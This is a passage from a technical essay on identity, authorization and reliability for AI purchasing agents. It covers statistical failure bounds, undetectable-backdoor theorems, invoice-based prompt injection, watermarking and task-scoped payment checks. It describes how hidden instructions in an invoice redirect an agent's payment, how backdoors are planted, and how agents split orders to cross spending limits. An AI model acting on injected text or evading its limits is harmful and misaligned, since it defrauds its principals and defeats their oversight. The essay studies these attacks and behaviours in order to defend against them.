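Suppose the agent fails on each order with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n orders without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean orders, the company can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million clean orders. An agent that places 200 orders a day would take 41 years to produce them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million orders.

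A thousand copies of the agent could place three million orders in 15 days, but the orders would hardly be independent. If every copy reads the same misleading web page, they may all fail because of it. Repeated success on the same easy page is also little more evidence than a single success.

The company also has to detect the failures. Nobody will read three million orders, so it will use an automatic grader, and if the grader catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The orders must also come from real use, because tests on invented prompts only bound the failure rate for invented prompts.

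Even a valid bound on an agent's failure rate gives little protection against an attacker. If an agent fails on one in a million variations of a seller's web page, an attacker with a copy of the open-weight model can try three million variations in private and have a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then use it on every purchasing agent of that type. Testers can also search for failures deliberately, which finds them much faster than random sampling. But a search that finds no failures doesn't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how the inputs it tried relate to those an attacker will try.

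### Backdoors that no test can find

The failures described so far were accidents, but the maker of a model might also plant one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-application classifier. The firm delivers an accurate classifier that also approves anyone who makes secret changes to a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm then sells applicants instructions for making these changes.

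Their definition of a backdoor combines a dishonest training procedure, which produces a classifier and a secret key, with an algorithm that uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the dishonest classifier from an honestly trained one.

Their most general theorem concerns a tester who can send inputs and see answers but can't read the classifier's code or weights. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier. In essence, the altered classifier treats some inconspicuous bits of the input as a signature on the rest and changes its answer when the signature is valid. Forging a signature is infeasible, so even with billions of trials the tester cannot find an input on which the altered and original classifiers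 differ. Someone who has seen several backdoored inputs still can't produce a new one.

Someone who can read the classifier might notice a signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simpler kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. Even a tester with the weights, the training data and those random numbers cannot efficiently detect the backdoor. The proof for Fourier features assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors, a relative of problems used in modern cryptography, is hard to solve, and the proof for networks assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

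Both theorems are about classifiers, and the stronger one doesn't cover the large language models that agents use. They show that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that any deployed model has one. Some defences are also possible. The client could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the trainer used them correctly, though this works only if the client also specifies the training algorithm. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but only if the client knows roughly how large the secret alteration is. Further training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

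*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that outsiders who can only slip bad examples into the training data are in a weaker position. If an attacker labels some training inputs as triggers and the model learns to recognise them, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a recogniser too. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard.

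The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and enough examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the trigger, set the weights directly or control the randomness of training. Even so, it narrows the problem. Backdoors that are provably impossible to find require unusual control over training, so the supplier depends on whoever trained the model. A matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor, since backdoored weights have a hash too. A proof of honest training would reduce this dependence. A useful first result would be such a proof for a language model large enough to run an agent, trained with random numbers that the trainer did not choose.

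### Contracts for behaviour

A company could also write down how its agent should behave and attach this specification to the agent's identity. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts an older software method in which programmers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. A contract for an agent has preconditions, invariants that must hold throughout a session, policies on the agent's actions, and recovery steps for when the agent breaks one of the softer rules.

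Because language models behave randomly, Bhardwaj uses three numbers to define compliance. An agent satisfies its contract at level (p, δ, k) if the contract holds with probability at least p, deviations stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent recovers within k steps. The purchasing agent's contract might require it to favour approved sellers in 99% of sessions and return to them within three steps whenever it strays.

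Bhardwaj also proves a bound on drift, the gradual movement of behaviour away from the specification. In the underlying model, drift D grows at a natural rate α, while corrections reduce it at a rate of γD. The two balance at

D* = α/γ.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, drift settles at 0.25 on average. The proof depends on this model of gradual drift with random noise, but a hidden instruction on a web page can change an agent's behaviour in one step.

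In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, agents under contract complied with hard constraints 88% to 100% of the time, and drift stayed below 0.27. Recovery succeeded in 100% of cases for the leading models but in as few as 17% for others. The monitoring also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, as expected, since those agents had no contract to check against. Bhardwaj designed both the contracts and the benchmark and has a patent pending, so an independent replication would be useful. Even if every session had been perfect, the rule of three would establish only that the failure rate was at most about one in 660.

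Reliability usually falls when agents work together. If five agents each meet their contract 95% of the time and fail independently, all five meet their contracts 77% of the time. The figure is 75% if their failures never coincide and 95% if they always fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) accepts Bhardwaj's framework and measures how much agents' failures depend on one another instead of assuming they are independent. This matters for agents that share a model, because they may well fail on the same inputs.

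Otsuka and colleagues object that contracts cover only observable behaviour, so an agent with a bad objective can satisfy every clause. A supplier may not mind much, as long as the clauses cover everything that could hurt it. Such clauses are harder to write, because no contract will list every foolish way to spend $480.

### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) compares an agent with itself, at different times and under different wordings, rather than with a specification, as a contract does. It defines five scores between 0 and 1. In the five experiments it reports, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, every reported score was exactly 0 or 1.

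| Score | What it measures | Experiments scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Share of repeated starts in which the agent describes itself as expected | 0 of 5 |
| Continuity | Share of questions about earlier turns that it answers correctly | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Share of answer pairs that agree when the question is reworded | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Similarity of its stated identity and goals from one session to the next | 3 of 5 |
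| Recovery | How far corrections bring it back after a disturbance | 1 of 5 |

Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that the zeros for identifiability partly reflect a strict matching rule. The zeros are not evidence that agents in general forget who they are, and a newer model might do far better.

The persistence score has a more serious flaw. It divides the change between consecutive sessions by the largest change between any two sessions. With only two sessions these are the same number, so almost any difference, even a trivial one, gives a score near 0. Over many sessions, the score can be too high. If an agent's goals move steadily in one direction through eleven sessions, each step is a tenth of the total, and the agent scores 0.9 despite ending far from where it started. Using a fixed scale, and comparing each session with the first as well as the previous one, would solve both problems.

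The scores also did not reliably predict useful behaviour. In one experiment the agent had perfect persistence both with and without a retrieval memory, yet it planned better without the memory. Perrier and Bennett's *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* offers a possible reason to distrust self-description altogether. An agent can say the right things about itself even when the constraints behind those statements are not active when it chooses an action. The purchasing agent may recite its approved-seller policy perfectly and later ignore it in the middle of an order, so a supplier would learn more from a record of the agent's orders than from its description of itself.

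### Recognising an agent by its actions

Someone can forge the records of an agent's actions. Suppose a company denies that its agent placed an order, and the only evidence is a log that passed through several other firms' servers. A behavioural watermark puts a secret pattern into the agent's choices, so that someone with the key can later check whether the log came from the company's agent.

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentAnchor. At each step, the agent's model assigns a probability to every available action. AgentAnchor uses a secret key, a public session number and a rough summary of what the agent has just seen to divide the actions into two groups, and the agent favours one group. A verifier with the key reconstructs the groups from the log and tests whether the agent chose actions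 from the favoured group more often than chance would explain.

The session number is there to prevent forgery. In schemes without one, the same situation produces the same preference every time, so an attacker who collects enough logs can learn the pattern. Rahaman and colleagues simulated an attacker who had seen 200 logs from a text-based household game and edited 50 unmarked logs to imitate the watermark. The results depended heavily on what went into the key:

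| Key depends on | Forgeries that passed as the claimed owner's | Forgeries attributed to the owner without a prior claim |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Preceding actions | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Situation only | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Situation and a fresh session number | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Situation and a session number the attacker has seen before | 44 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

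By the rule of three, 0 forgeries out of 50 is compatible with a forgery rate of up to 6%. Rahaman and colleagues also argue mathematically that the rate is at most about one in a thousand for fresh sessions, provided the keyed hash is secure. The protection disappears when sessions repeat, so someone must issue the session numbers and check that they are new. The supplier could do this when the purchasing agent connects.

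Genuine logs are harder to confirm. The verifier correctly attributed 42 of 50 single logs from the game but only 13 of 30 from a simulated shop. It attributed every group of five logs correctly in both settings. Deleting 30% of the steps reduced correct attributions of single game logs to zero. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that the agent is innocent. Anyone given the key can also forge logs.

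The watermark can also change the agent's choices considerably. When the two groups of actions start out equally likely, the permitted shift raises the favoured group's probability to about 91%. This is harmless when the agent is choosing between two identical staplers, but it could matter for other choices, and Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that the agent stays equally useful. More fundamentally, a watermark helps establish whose agent acted in the past, but it gives the supplier no reason to expect sensible orders from that agent in future.

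### Replacing the verdict with an estimate

A credential is normally either valid or revoked. Otsuka and colleagues propose replacing this status with a continuously updated probability that an agent's behaviour matches what has been claimed about it. A declaration layer would record what the agent or its principal claims, an observation layer would record what the agent does, and a confidence layer would compare the two to calculate the probability. If the purchasing agent began ordering from unfamiliar sellers, its score would fall, alerting the operator before anything had clearly gone wrong.

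This fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no credential does, but the proposal leaves open how to compute the probability. Its suggested axes include legal standing, which hardly changes from one order to the next. A single score also combines causes that need different remedies, such as a stolen key, which has to be replaced, and a faulty update, which has to be rolled back.

Otsuka and colleagues also want anomaly detection built into credential checks, so that a hijacked agent loses its credential automatically. If 10 of 10,000 sessions are compromised, a detector that catches 99% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag, on average, about 10 compromised sessions and 100 honest ones. Automatic revocation would therefore cut off about ten honest sessions for every compromised one.

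For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1% with no loss of sensitivity. A second detector of the same quality would raise the share of correct flags from 9% to 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. They probably wouldn't be, because both detectors would tend to flag honest but unusual orders, such as furniture for a new office. Automatic revocation also lets attackers shut down an honest agent by making it behave strangely.

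The usual reply is that a flag needn't lead to revocation. The relying party can log the session more closely, delay the order, lower the spending limit or ask the employee to confirm. When 9% of flags are correct, stopping flagged sessions is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop costs less than about a tenth of the loss that a rightful stop prevents. The purchasing agent can lose at most $500, so stopping it isn't worthwhile if the disruption costs more than about $50. Asking the employee to confirm is easily worthwhile. At two minutes each, 110 confirmations take less than four hours across 10,000 sessions.

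This reply is convincing for orders that can wait, but less so when irreversible damage takes only seconds, or when employees get so used to confirming that they stop reading. The right response also depends on how common attacks are at that moment. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions were compromised, 92% of the same detector's flags would be correct, and automatic revocation might be sensible. A relying party therefore needs an estimate of the current attack rate as well as the detector's error rates.

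### Agents as trajectories

All of these methods assume that the agent persists. Truong, in a 2026 paper on the Zenodo repository, rejects that assumption: "Agents are not subjects. They are trajectories." Identity systems attach credentials, roles and audit trails to a named principal whose behaviour is assumed to be stable. In Truong's view, an agent that develops through its interactions has no stable core. It has a "behavior envelope", and its identity at any moment is a product of its context, tools, prompt and earlier exchanges with other agents.

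This is largely right as a description of behaviour, and close to the premise that context matters, but it is weaker as an objection to credentials. A credential can show which key signed an order or who granted permission even if the agent behaves inconsistently. Companies, similarly, change their staff and policies and still sign contracts under one name. Engineers can also identify a particular trajectory, because the starting configuration, session number and log together pick out one course of events. AgentAnchor's keys already depend on the session.

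Truong's objection is stronger against reputation. *Dissociative Identity*, a paper on trust between unfamiliar agents, argues that reputation presupposes a persistent identity with continuity of behaviour. A supplier that relies on a purchasing agent's 2,000 good orders assumes that whatever produced them will also produce the next one. After a change of model, that assumption may be false even though the name and keys are the same. The supplier could attach the reputation to the company instead, since the company persists and has something to lose. It would then be judging how carefully the company manages its agents, which is useful but less informative about any particular order.

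### Claims that someone could test

No identity system can prove that an agent will behave well in every future context, but a narrower claim can still be useful if it specifies where it applies. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this by pairing every guarantee with an assumption about the environment. For example, an agent might guarantee to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming the policy service supplies valid authorisation data. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) adds an input domain and a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to act or passing the task to a person. It also allows limits that change often to be kept in a separately versioned document.

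For the purchasing agent, such a claim could be that this exact configuration, when ordering from the approved catalogue, picks the wrong product in fewer than one order in 10,000, at 95% confidence. About 30,000 orders from real use with no wrong product would support that. The supplier should be able to check whether a new order falls within the claim's domain, and treat the claim as not applying if it doesn't. One sign of progress would be independent testers taking a few hundred published claims, running new trials within each stated domain, and finding that about 95% of the bounds held.

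Updates are the main practical obstacle, because evidence about an agent's behaviour applies only to the version that produced it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 trials of each version, and a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% requires about 235,000. Replaying the same recorded contexts through both versions could reduce these numbers, since much of the variation comes from the contexts. Researchers would first have to measure how much an unchanged agent's results vary from week to week, so that they can distinguish a change in the agent from ordinary variation.

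Confidence scores need a similar test. A score is calibrated if, among sessions rated 99% likely to be sound, about 1% turn out not to be. Checking this requires sessions whose true state is known, and compromised sessions are rare. Developers could add simulated compromises, but would then have to report results at a realistic attack rate and against attackers who know how the score works. The results would be convincing if the score stayed calibrated after a model update and against a type of attack its developers had not seen.

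## Whether an authorised action is what the principal meant

An agent with a good test record can still take an action that passes every check but its principal never wanted. Suppose the purchasing agent receives a supplier's invoice for $480 of toner. The agent treats text in the invoice as an instruction and sends the money to an account unrelated to the supplier. The agent's certificate is genuine, its token covers payments, and the amount is under $500, so the bank has no reason to refuse the payment.

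In *Identity, Authorization, and Trust in Agentic LLM Systems*, Vargas, Xu and colleagues describe a similar case. An office worker asks her email assistant to summarise her unread mail and draft replies, then goes into a meeting. One of the messages is an invoice with hidden instructions, and the assistant starts a wire transfer three hops downstream of her request. The audit log attributes the transfer to her.

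### The confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits an older weakness, which Norman Hardy named the confused deputy in a 1988 paper about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell it where to put debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output destroyed the billing records.

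Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user who may not write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, so the mistake can't happen. A company could do the same for payments by issuing its agent a separate permission for each supplier's account. An account number on an invoice would then not be enough by itself to let the agent pay that account. But the employee in the example has let her agent pay anyone up to $500, which leaves the choice of account to the model.

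The model reads her request and the invoice as one stream of text. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) states that language models cannot distinguish instructions from data, and quotes OpenAI's head of information security calling prompt injection "an unsolved problem". "Cannot" is a little strong, because developers train models to ignore instructions embedded in data and often succeed. But training doesn't give the kind of guarantee that an operating system gives when it refuses to open a file.

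### Hijacking, misunderstanding and other aims

The invoice is a case of hijacking. The employee's wishes are clear, and an outsider has diverted the agent from them.

An agent can also misunderstand a request without an attacker being involved. If the employee writes "reorder the usual toner", the agent may buy the cartridge she ordered most often last year, when she meant the one for the new printer. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that people expressed their intent to older software through button clicks and forms, which leave a clear record. An agent has to infer intent from emails, scanned documents or a voice message. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* lists misinterpretation as a separate failure, in which a valid instruction is correctly authorised and executed but still violates the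 person's intent.

An agent may also understand the request but pursue another aim. For example, an agent trained to finish its tasks might split a $900 order in two to stay under a $500 limit per order. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests for similar behaviour by giving agents tasks that they cannot complete without crossing a written limit. The right response is to stop, and in some runs an agent did so even after finding a way to cross the limit.

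The bank receives the same correctly signed payment in all three cases, but they need different remedies. Vargas and colleagues insist that the failures they describe are identity problems and not alignment problems, meaning that they don't stem from a model with the wrong aims. This is persuasive for the invoice, because a tighter grant would have blocked the payment whatever the model was trying to do. But a tighter grant won't help the agent work out which cartridge the employee meant, and it only limits the damage from an agent with aims of its own.

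### Whether intent is undecidable

Vargas and colleagues are among those who see intent as the hard limit. They claim that for expressive natural-language tasks, proving that a model's interpretation matches the user's intent is undecidable in the general case. They make the claim on a slide, without a proof.

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that it is undecidable whether a program has a given property if that property depends on what the program does rather than how its code is written, and if some programs have the property and others lack it.

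No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever pay an unregistered account. Suppose one could. For any program P that makes no payments, one could write a new program that runs P and then pays an unregistered account. The new program makes that payment only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

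This argument depends on programs having unlimited memory and running time. A language model has fixed weights, calculates with numbers of limited precision and accepts a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, a checker could run the model on every input with every random seed and record the results. Any well-defined property of the model's outputs is therefore decidable, although the check would take far longer than the age of the universe. Engineers often avoid such long checks by checking only programs of a restricted kind, or by allowing the checker to return "don't know".

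An agent that can write and run its own code and has unlimited storage is closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers. Capping its steps and storage makes the system finite again.

The bank also has a much easier task than predicting what the agent would do with every conceivable invoice. It only has to compare the payee and amount of one proposed payment with a written rule, which it can do almost instantly.

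The deeper difficulty is that Rice's theorem starts from a precisely defined property, and nobody has precisely defined "matches what the employee meant". IETF's *Authorization use cases* (draft, August 2026) defines intent as a high-level description of a goal, such as booking a flight to Hawaii for next week. That description leaves open the price, the airline and whether a stopover is acceptable. The traveller may not have decided these things herself, in which case no amount of computing power could determine what she meant.

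Otsuka and colleagues ask whether semantic intent can ever be cryptographically proven. A signature can prove that the employee approved a particular statement, but not that the statement captured everything she wanted, so the bank cannot prove wishes she left unstated. This limit is narrower than the undecidability claim suggests, because she can state many of her wishes in advance. She clearly wanted the toner supplier to receive the $480, and a written task that specified the payee's account would have stopped the payment.

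### Fitting permissions to the task

Normally an agent asks the authorization server for the scopes it thinks it needs, and the server grants any that the agent is allowed to have, without seeing the task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) adds a trusted proxy that records the user's request and forwards it to the server. A language model at the server compares the request with the name and description of each tool the agent asks for, and the server issues a token only for the tools that fit the request.

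The test used GPT-4o and synthetic tasks for the tools of 12 real MCP servers. The last column below follows from the reported precision and recall, assuming the test had equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable requests.

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Suitable requests approved | Unsuitable requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 99% | About 7% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 82% | About 10% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 57% | About 13% |

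If the server independently approves each of three necessary tools with probability 0.57, it approves all three only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of the time, and the agent gets stuck on the other 81% of tasks. El Helou and colleagues report a similar false negative rate of 78% for three-tool tasks when they combine the decisions. The unsuitable requests were random picks from the same server or another one, so an attacker who chose them carefully might get more of them approved.

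How people phrase the task seems to matter a lot. On a public dataset whose tasks read more like lists of actions, the same matcher approved 86% of suitable requests for three-tool tasks, 29 percentage points more.

Newer systems look better, though their figures measure different things. *CAPMAS* (2026) trained a small text encoder on two datasets, including El Helou and colleagues', and the encoder retrieved exactly the right set of permissions about 91% of the time, in 17 milliseconds. It had seen every available tool description in training, which is realistic for a company's own systems but less so for an agent that deals with unfamiliar suppliers. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) instead trains the delegating agent to grant narrower permissions. In its case study of a disputed boundary change, the agent gave three subagents (an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst)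 only the tools and folders each one needed, and still completed the task.

Task matching would not have stopped the payment to the wrong account. Paying for toner requires the payment tool, so the matcher correctly approves the tool, and the account number is just something the agent enters when using it. A fixed scope also doesn't track how many payments the agent has made. In a pilot for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an agent duplicated a legitimate payment, and the scope allowed it.

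*Bounded Agents* (2026) extends scopes to cover combinations of actions. Each scope lists the permitted resources, action types and classes of data, and also pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. A company could let its agent change a supplier's bank details and make payments, but forbid it from doing both in the same task. The rule is only as precise as the action types. If "update record" covers both bank details and phone numbers, the company can't stop the agent from combining a payment with a change of bank details without also stopping it from combining a payment with a change of phone number.

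A model can also choose the wrong scope at the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may select the scope, while cryptography prevents later delegation from expanding it. This protection applies whether or not the model chose correctly.

### Checking each call against a signed task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that refining scopes will never be enough. A $500 limit doesn't mean the agent may pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. For a task such as "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", nobody can put the right amount in a scope beforehand, because the amount depends on a balance the agent has yet to look up.

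In PAuth, the task is the authorization. The user signs a task written in ordinary language, and it goes to the servers involved. Each server uses a language model once, to translate the task into a formula for the call it should receive. For example, Chase's formula might specify a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance. When Citi reports a balance of $400, it sends a signed package, called an envelope, containing the figure and a record of how it was produced. Chase can then use ordinary code to confirm that $100 is correct. A request for $101, or for $100 to anyone else, triggers a question to the user.

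In tests by Sharma and colleagues, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed amounts or recipients, substituted tools or skipped conditions. By the rule of three, these results are compatible with PAuth blocking up to 3% of legitimate tasks and missing up to about 0.5% of adversarial calls. These bounds apply only to tasks and calls like those tested, and the researchers generated the adversarial calls themselves.

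PAuth's protection doesn't depend on why the agent strays, so it covers hijacking and other aims equally. It does depend on where each value is supposed to come from. If the employee's task is to pay the toner supplier at the account in the company's supplier register, the bank will require an account number signed by the register and reject the one in the invoice. If the task is to pay whatever account is on the invoice, the fraudulent account may pass, because the task makes the invoice the authority for the account number and PAuth assumes that servers provide accurate data when they are the authority for it.

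PAuth also assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the server's model translates it correctly and that the user reviews every task carefully before submitting it. Four models made no translation errors on the cases taken from AgentDojo, an existing test framework for agent security. Sharma and colleagues expect some errors on harder tasks, but because PAuth refuses by default, most of these should lead to an unnecessary question rather than a wrongful payment.

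Open-ended tasks are more of a problem. "Restock the third floor" doesn't determine which chair to buy, so no formula can pick out the right order. The user could add conditions, such as approved sellers and a maximum price, but the agent would still choose freely among the chairs that meet them.

In *Who Approved This Request?*, presented at an IETF meeting, Jiang, Li and colleagues propose adding a similar check to OAuth. In their example, a user asks for a refund of up to $50 on one order, but an agent with a valid payment token obtains $5,000 on another. An "admission point" would check the request's origin, the applicable policy and the user's consent before the request took effect. A common format for these checks would help, since PAuth works only when every server on the route supports it.

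### Decisions outside the model

For consequential actions, Vargas and colleagues want a component other than the language model that proposed the action to authorise it. Rajagopalan and Rao built a system on this principle. Small programs called policy enforcement points intercept each attempt to use a tool, fetch data or call a model, and check it against policies in a language called MAPL. A policy has allowed resources R, denied resources D and constraints C, such as a maximum amount. When a company-wide policy and a department's policy both apply, they combine as

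(R₁ ∩ R₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, the stricter of C₁ and C₂).

An action must therefore satisfy both policies, and a lower-level policy can only add restrictions. A policy can also require signed evidence of an earlier step, such as someone in accounts confirming a new bank account by telephone. Text in an invoice cannot override such a rule, because the enforcement point doesn't interpret the text.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system caught every violation in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security. The tests measure whether the system enforces the policies it is given, and users have to supply those policies. A missing policy adds no constraints, so if nobody wrote a rule about new bank accounts, the payment can go through. PAuth has the opposite default, which is safer but generates more questions.

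Some limits are too loosely worded for fixed rules. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether limits survive when agents pass work to one another, uses a checker that combines code with a language model. Each tool has a rule that allows it for the current request, allows it after the user's approval or forbids it. Code looks up the rule. If simple matching cannot determine whether the details of the call fit the scope, a separate model judges them. If that model fails, the checker records the result as uncertain and does not treat it as permission. This arrangement is sensible, but a language model used as a checker can also misread things. It is safest when it is given only the proposed call and the scope, and never the invoice.

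Another approach is to restrict what outside data can do. According to Sharma and colleagues, the systems CaMeL and FIDES use taint tracking, which labels data from untrusted sources and limits its flow into sensitive actions. The agent's software could label everything in the invoice as untrusted and refuse to use an untrusted account number in a payment. It would still have to accept the invoice number and perhaps the amount, so somebody must decide which fields the invoice may supply.

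Text can also influence a decision without supplying any of its values. For example, text in an invoice might lead the agent to switch to another approved supplier, whose account number comes from the company's own register and has no taint. To catch this, the software would have to treat every choice the model makes after reading the invoice as untrusted, which would block much of the agent's useful work. Having the model plan its steps before it reads any outside text avoids some of this problem, but that isn't always possible when the task depends on what the documents contain.

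### Human approval and its fatigue

The employee knows best what she meant, so an agent can check by asking her. But in its August 2026 post, NIST warns that relying heavily on such requests leads to "consent fatigue". It compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until she approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can teach its user the same habit. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and Sharma and colleagues argue that people who cannot follow a stream of technical requests will switch on automatic approval.

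Careless approval can be worse than none, because the log records the employee's consent to a payment she never really considered. NIST makes this point about accountability, and adds that an agent can misuse the mechanism for asking users questions by requesting a password through it.

NIST mentions pre-approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of questions. The employee would approve a whole plan, such as buying two named cartridges from the usual supplier for at most $480 and paying the account on file, and the agent would ask her again only if it had to depart from the plan. Sharma and colleagues' test tasks give a rough idea of the reduction. Of the 100 tasks, 44 need at least three calls, and 26 of those need at least five. If the other 56 need at least one each, approving every call would take at least 56 + 18 × 3 + 26 × 5 = 240 decisions, compared with 100 for approving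 each task.

The plan has to exist before the agent reads the invoice, or the invoice can influence the plan. Trusted software also has to display the plan, since a hijacked agent could show the employee one plan and carry out another. She may also read a three-page plan no more carefully than she read the individual requests.

When nobody can plan a task in advance, limiting the damage an agent can do is more reliable than guessing the user's intent. *From Scopes To Intent*, by Hingnikar and Aguiar of the identity company Okta, acknowledges that inferring intent is an unsolved problem. It cites advice to lead with containment when an agent's path isn't known in advance, and to treat a record of the agent's mission as a governance document, not a safety guarantee. For the purchasing agent, containment might mean a lower payment limit for new payees and a day's delay before money leaves the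 account.

### Making intent easier to check

Researchers could start with task languages narrow enough for software to check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting natural-language instructions into structured permissions that people can audit and that have a version history. A routine purchase might need only about ten fields, including the item, supplier, source of the account number, maximum price, number of payments and expiry date. The server could use the number of payments to catch the duplicate payment, as long as it keeps a record of what it has already paid.

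The main uncertainty is whether people notice when software has translated their request wrongly. Researchers could show employees several hundred translated requests, some with planted errors, and count how many of the errors the employees approve. They should also measure what share of a company's real requests can be expressed in the language the software translates into. The language would be valuable if it covered most purchases and employees caught nearly all the planted errors, even if a person still had to handle the remaining purchases.

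A second line of research would trace which inputs influenced an action. One method is to replay the agent's decision with the invoice text removed or replaced by a harmless version. If the payee changes, the text probably influenced it. Because models often sample their outputs randomly, a single changed answer is weak evidence, and researchers would need repeated runs or a fixed random seed. Some influence is legitimate, since the invoice should affect the amount. A useful tracker would identify which document affected which field, even in attacks its developers had not seen, without flagging most honest invoices.

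Tests should also score actions that were authorised but unwanted. Each test case should include the agent's formal scope and a separate description of what the principal wanted, hidden from both the agent and the checker. Hijacking, misunderstanding and the pursuit of other aims should get separate scores, because a defence against one may not work against the others. Each hostile case should be paired with a similar harmless one, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything.

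*Compromise Is Not Consequence* shows how tests of prompt-injection defences can mislead. It planned 96 runs of one small model on AgentDojo tasks. In one task the agent never reached the injected text, so a defence that did nothing would look perfect. The 95% intervals for its two main comparisons are also wide, running from 25 to 92 and from 8 to 67 percentage points. Larger tests should report how often the agent read the attack and how often it finished the ordinary task.

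For misunderstandings, researchers will also need several people to judge each action, preferably including the person who made the request. If two colleagues disagree about one order in ten, a checker that agrees with one of them 95% of the time may have learned little beyond that person's preferences. A checker would be more convincing if it substantially cut unwanted payments on requests where the judges agreed, asked the employee about most of the others, and kept doing both when attackers knew how it worked.

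## Which copy continues the agent after copying, moving or updating

A bank that checks a payment against the employee's signed task also has to know that the agent presenting the task is the one she gave it to. Over a year, the company may restart the purchasing agent, move it to another server, replace its model, correct its memory and run several copies at once. Unlike secret copying, these changes all have the company's approval, but after each one the bank, the suppliers and the employee may still disagree about whether they are dealing with the same agent.

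### Six changes to the purchasing agent

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose a definition that settles many cases. Under it, the lasting part of an agent is its installed identity (such as its name, relationships and values), its private memory (including unfinished work) and its "body" (its code, prompts, tools and policies). The model, the software that runs it in a loop, the server and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent can all be replaced. In an ordinary move, the identity and body stay at the same version, while the memory may grow but not start again from nothing.

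The table applies their list of lifecycle operations to the purchasing agent. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state.

| Change | Example | Same agent, according to Zhao and Zhao? | Difficulty in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The process crashes and the company starts it again | Yes | The new process has a new certificate |
| Migration | The agent moves from a laptop to a data centre | Yes, once the old copy has stopped and the new one passes its checks | If the old copy fails to stop, two are running |
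| Model replacement | A new model gets the same prompt, tools and memory | Yes, as a kind of migration | The suppliers' experience was with the old model |
| Memory edit | The company deletes a wrong supplier record | Yes, if someone authorised the repair | The agent may forget what it has spent |
| Parallel copies | A second copy starts from the same checkpoint in a busy week | Both share a history, but only coordination can give one of them sole authority | Both may pay the same invoice |
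| Fork | Another department takes a copy and runs it under its own rules | No, the copy is a new agent | The new agent still knows the old one's secrets |

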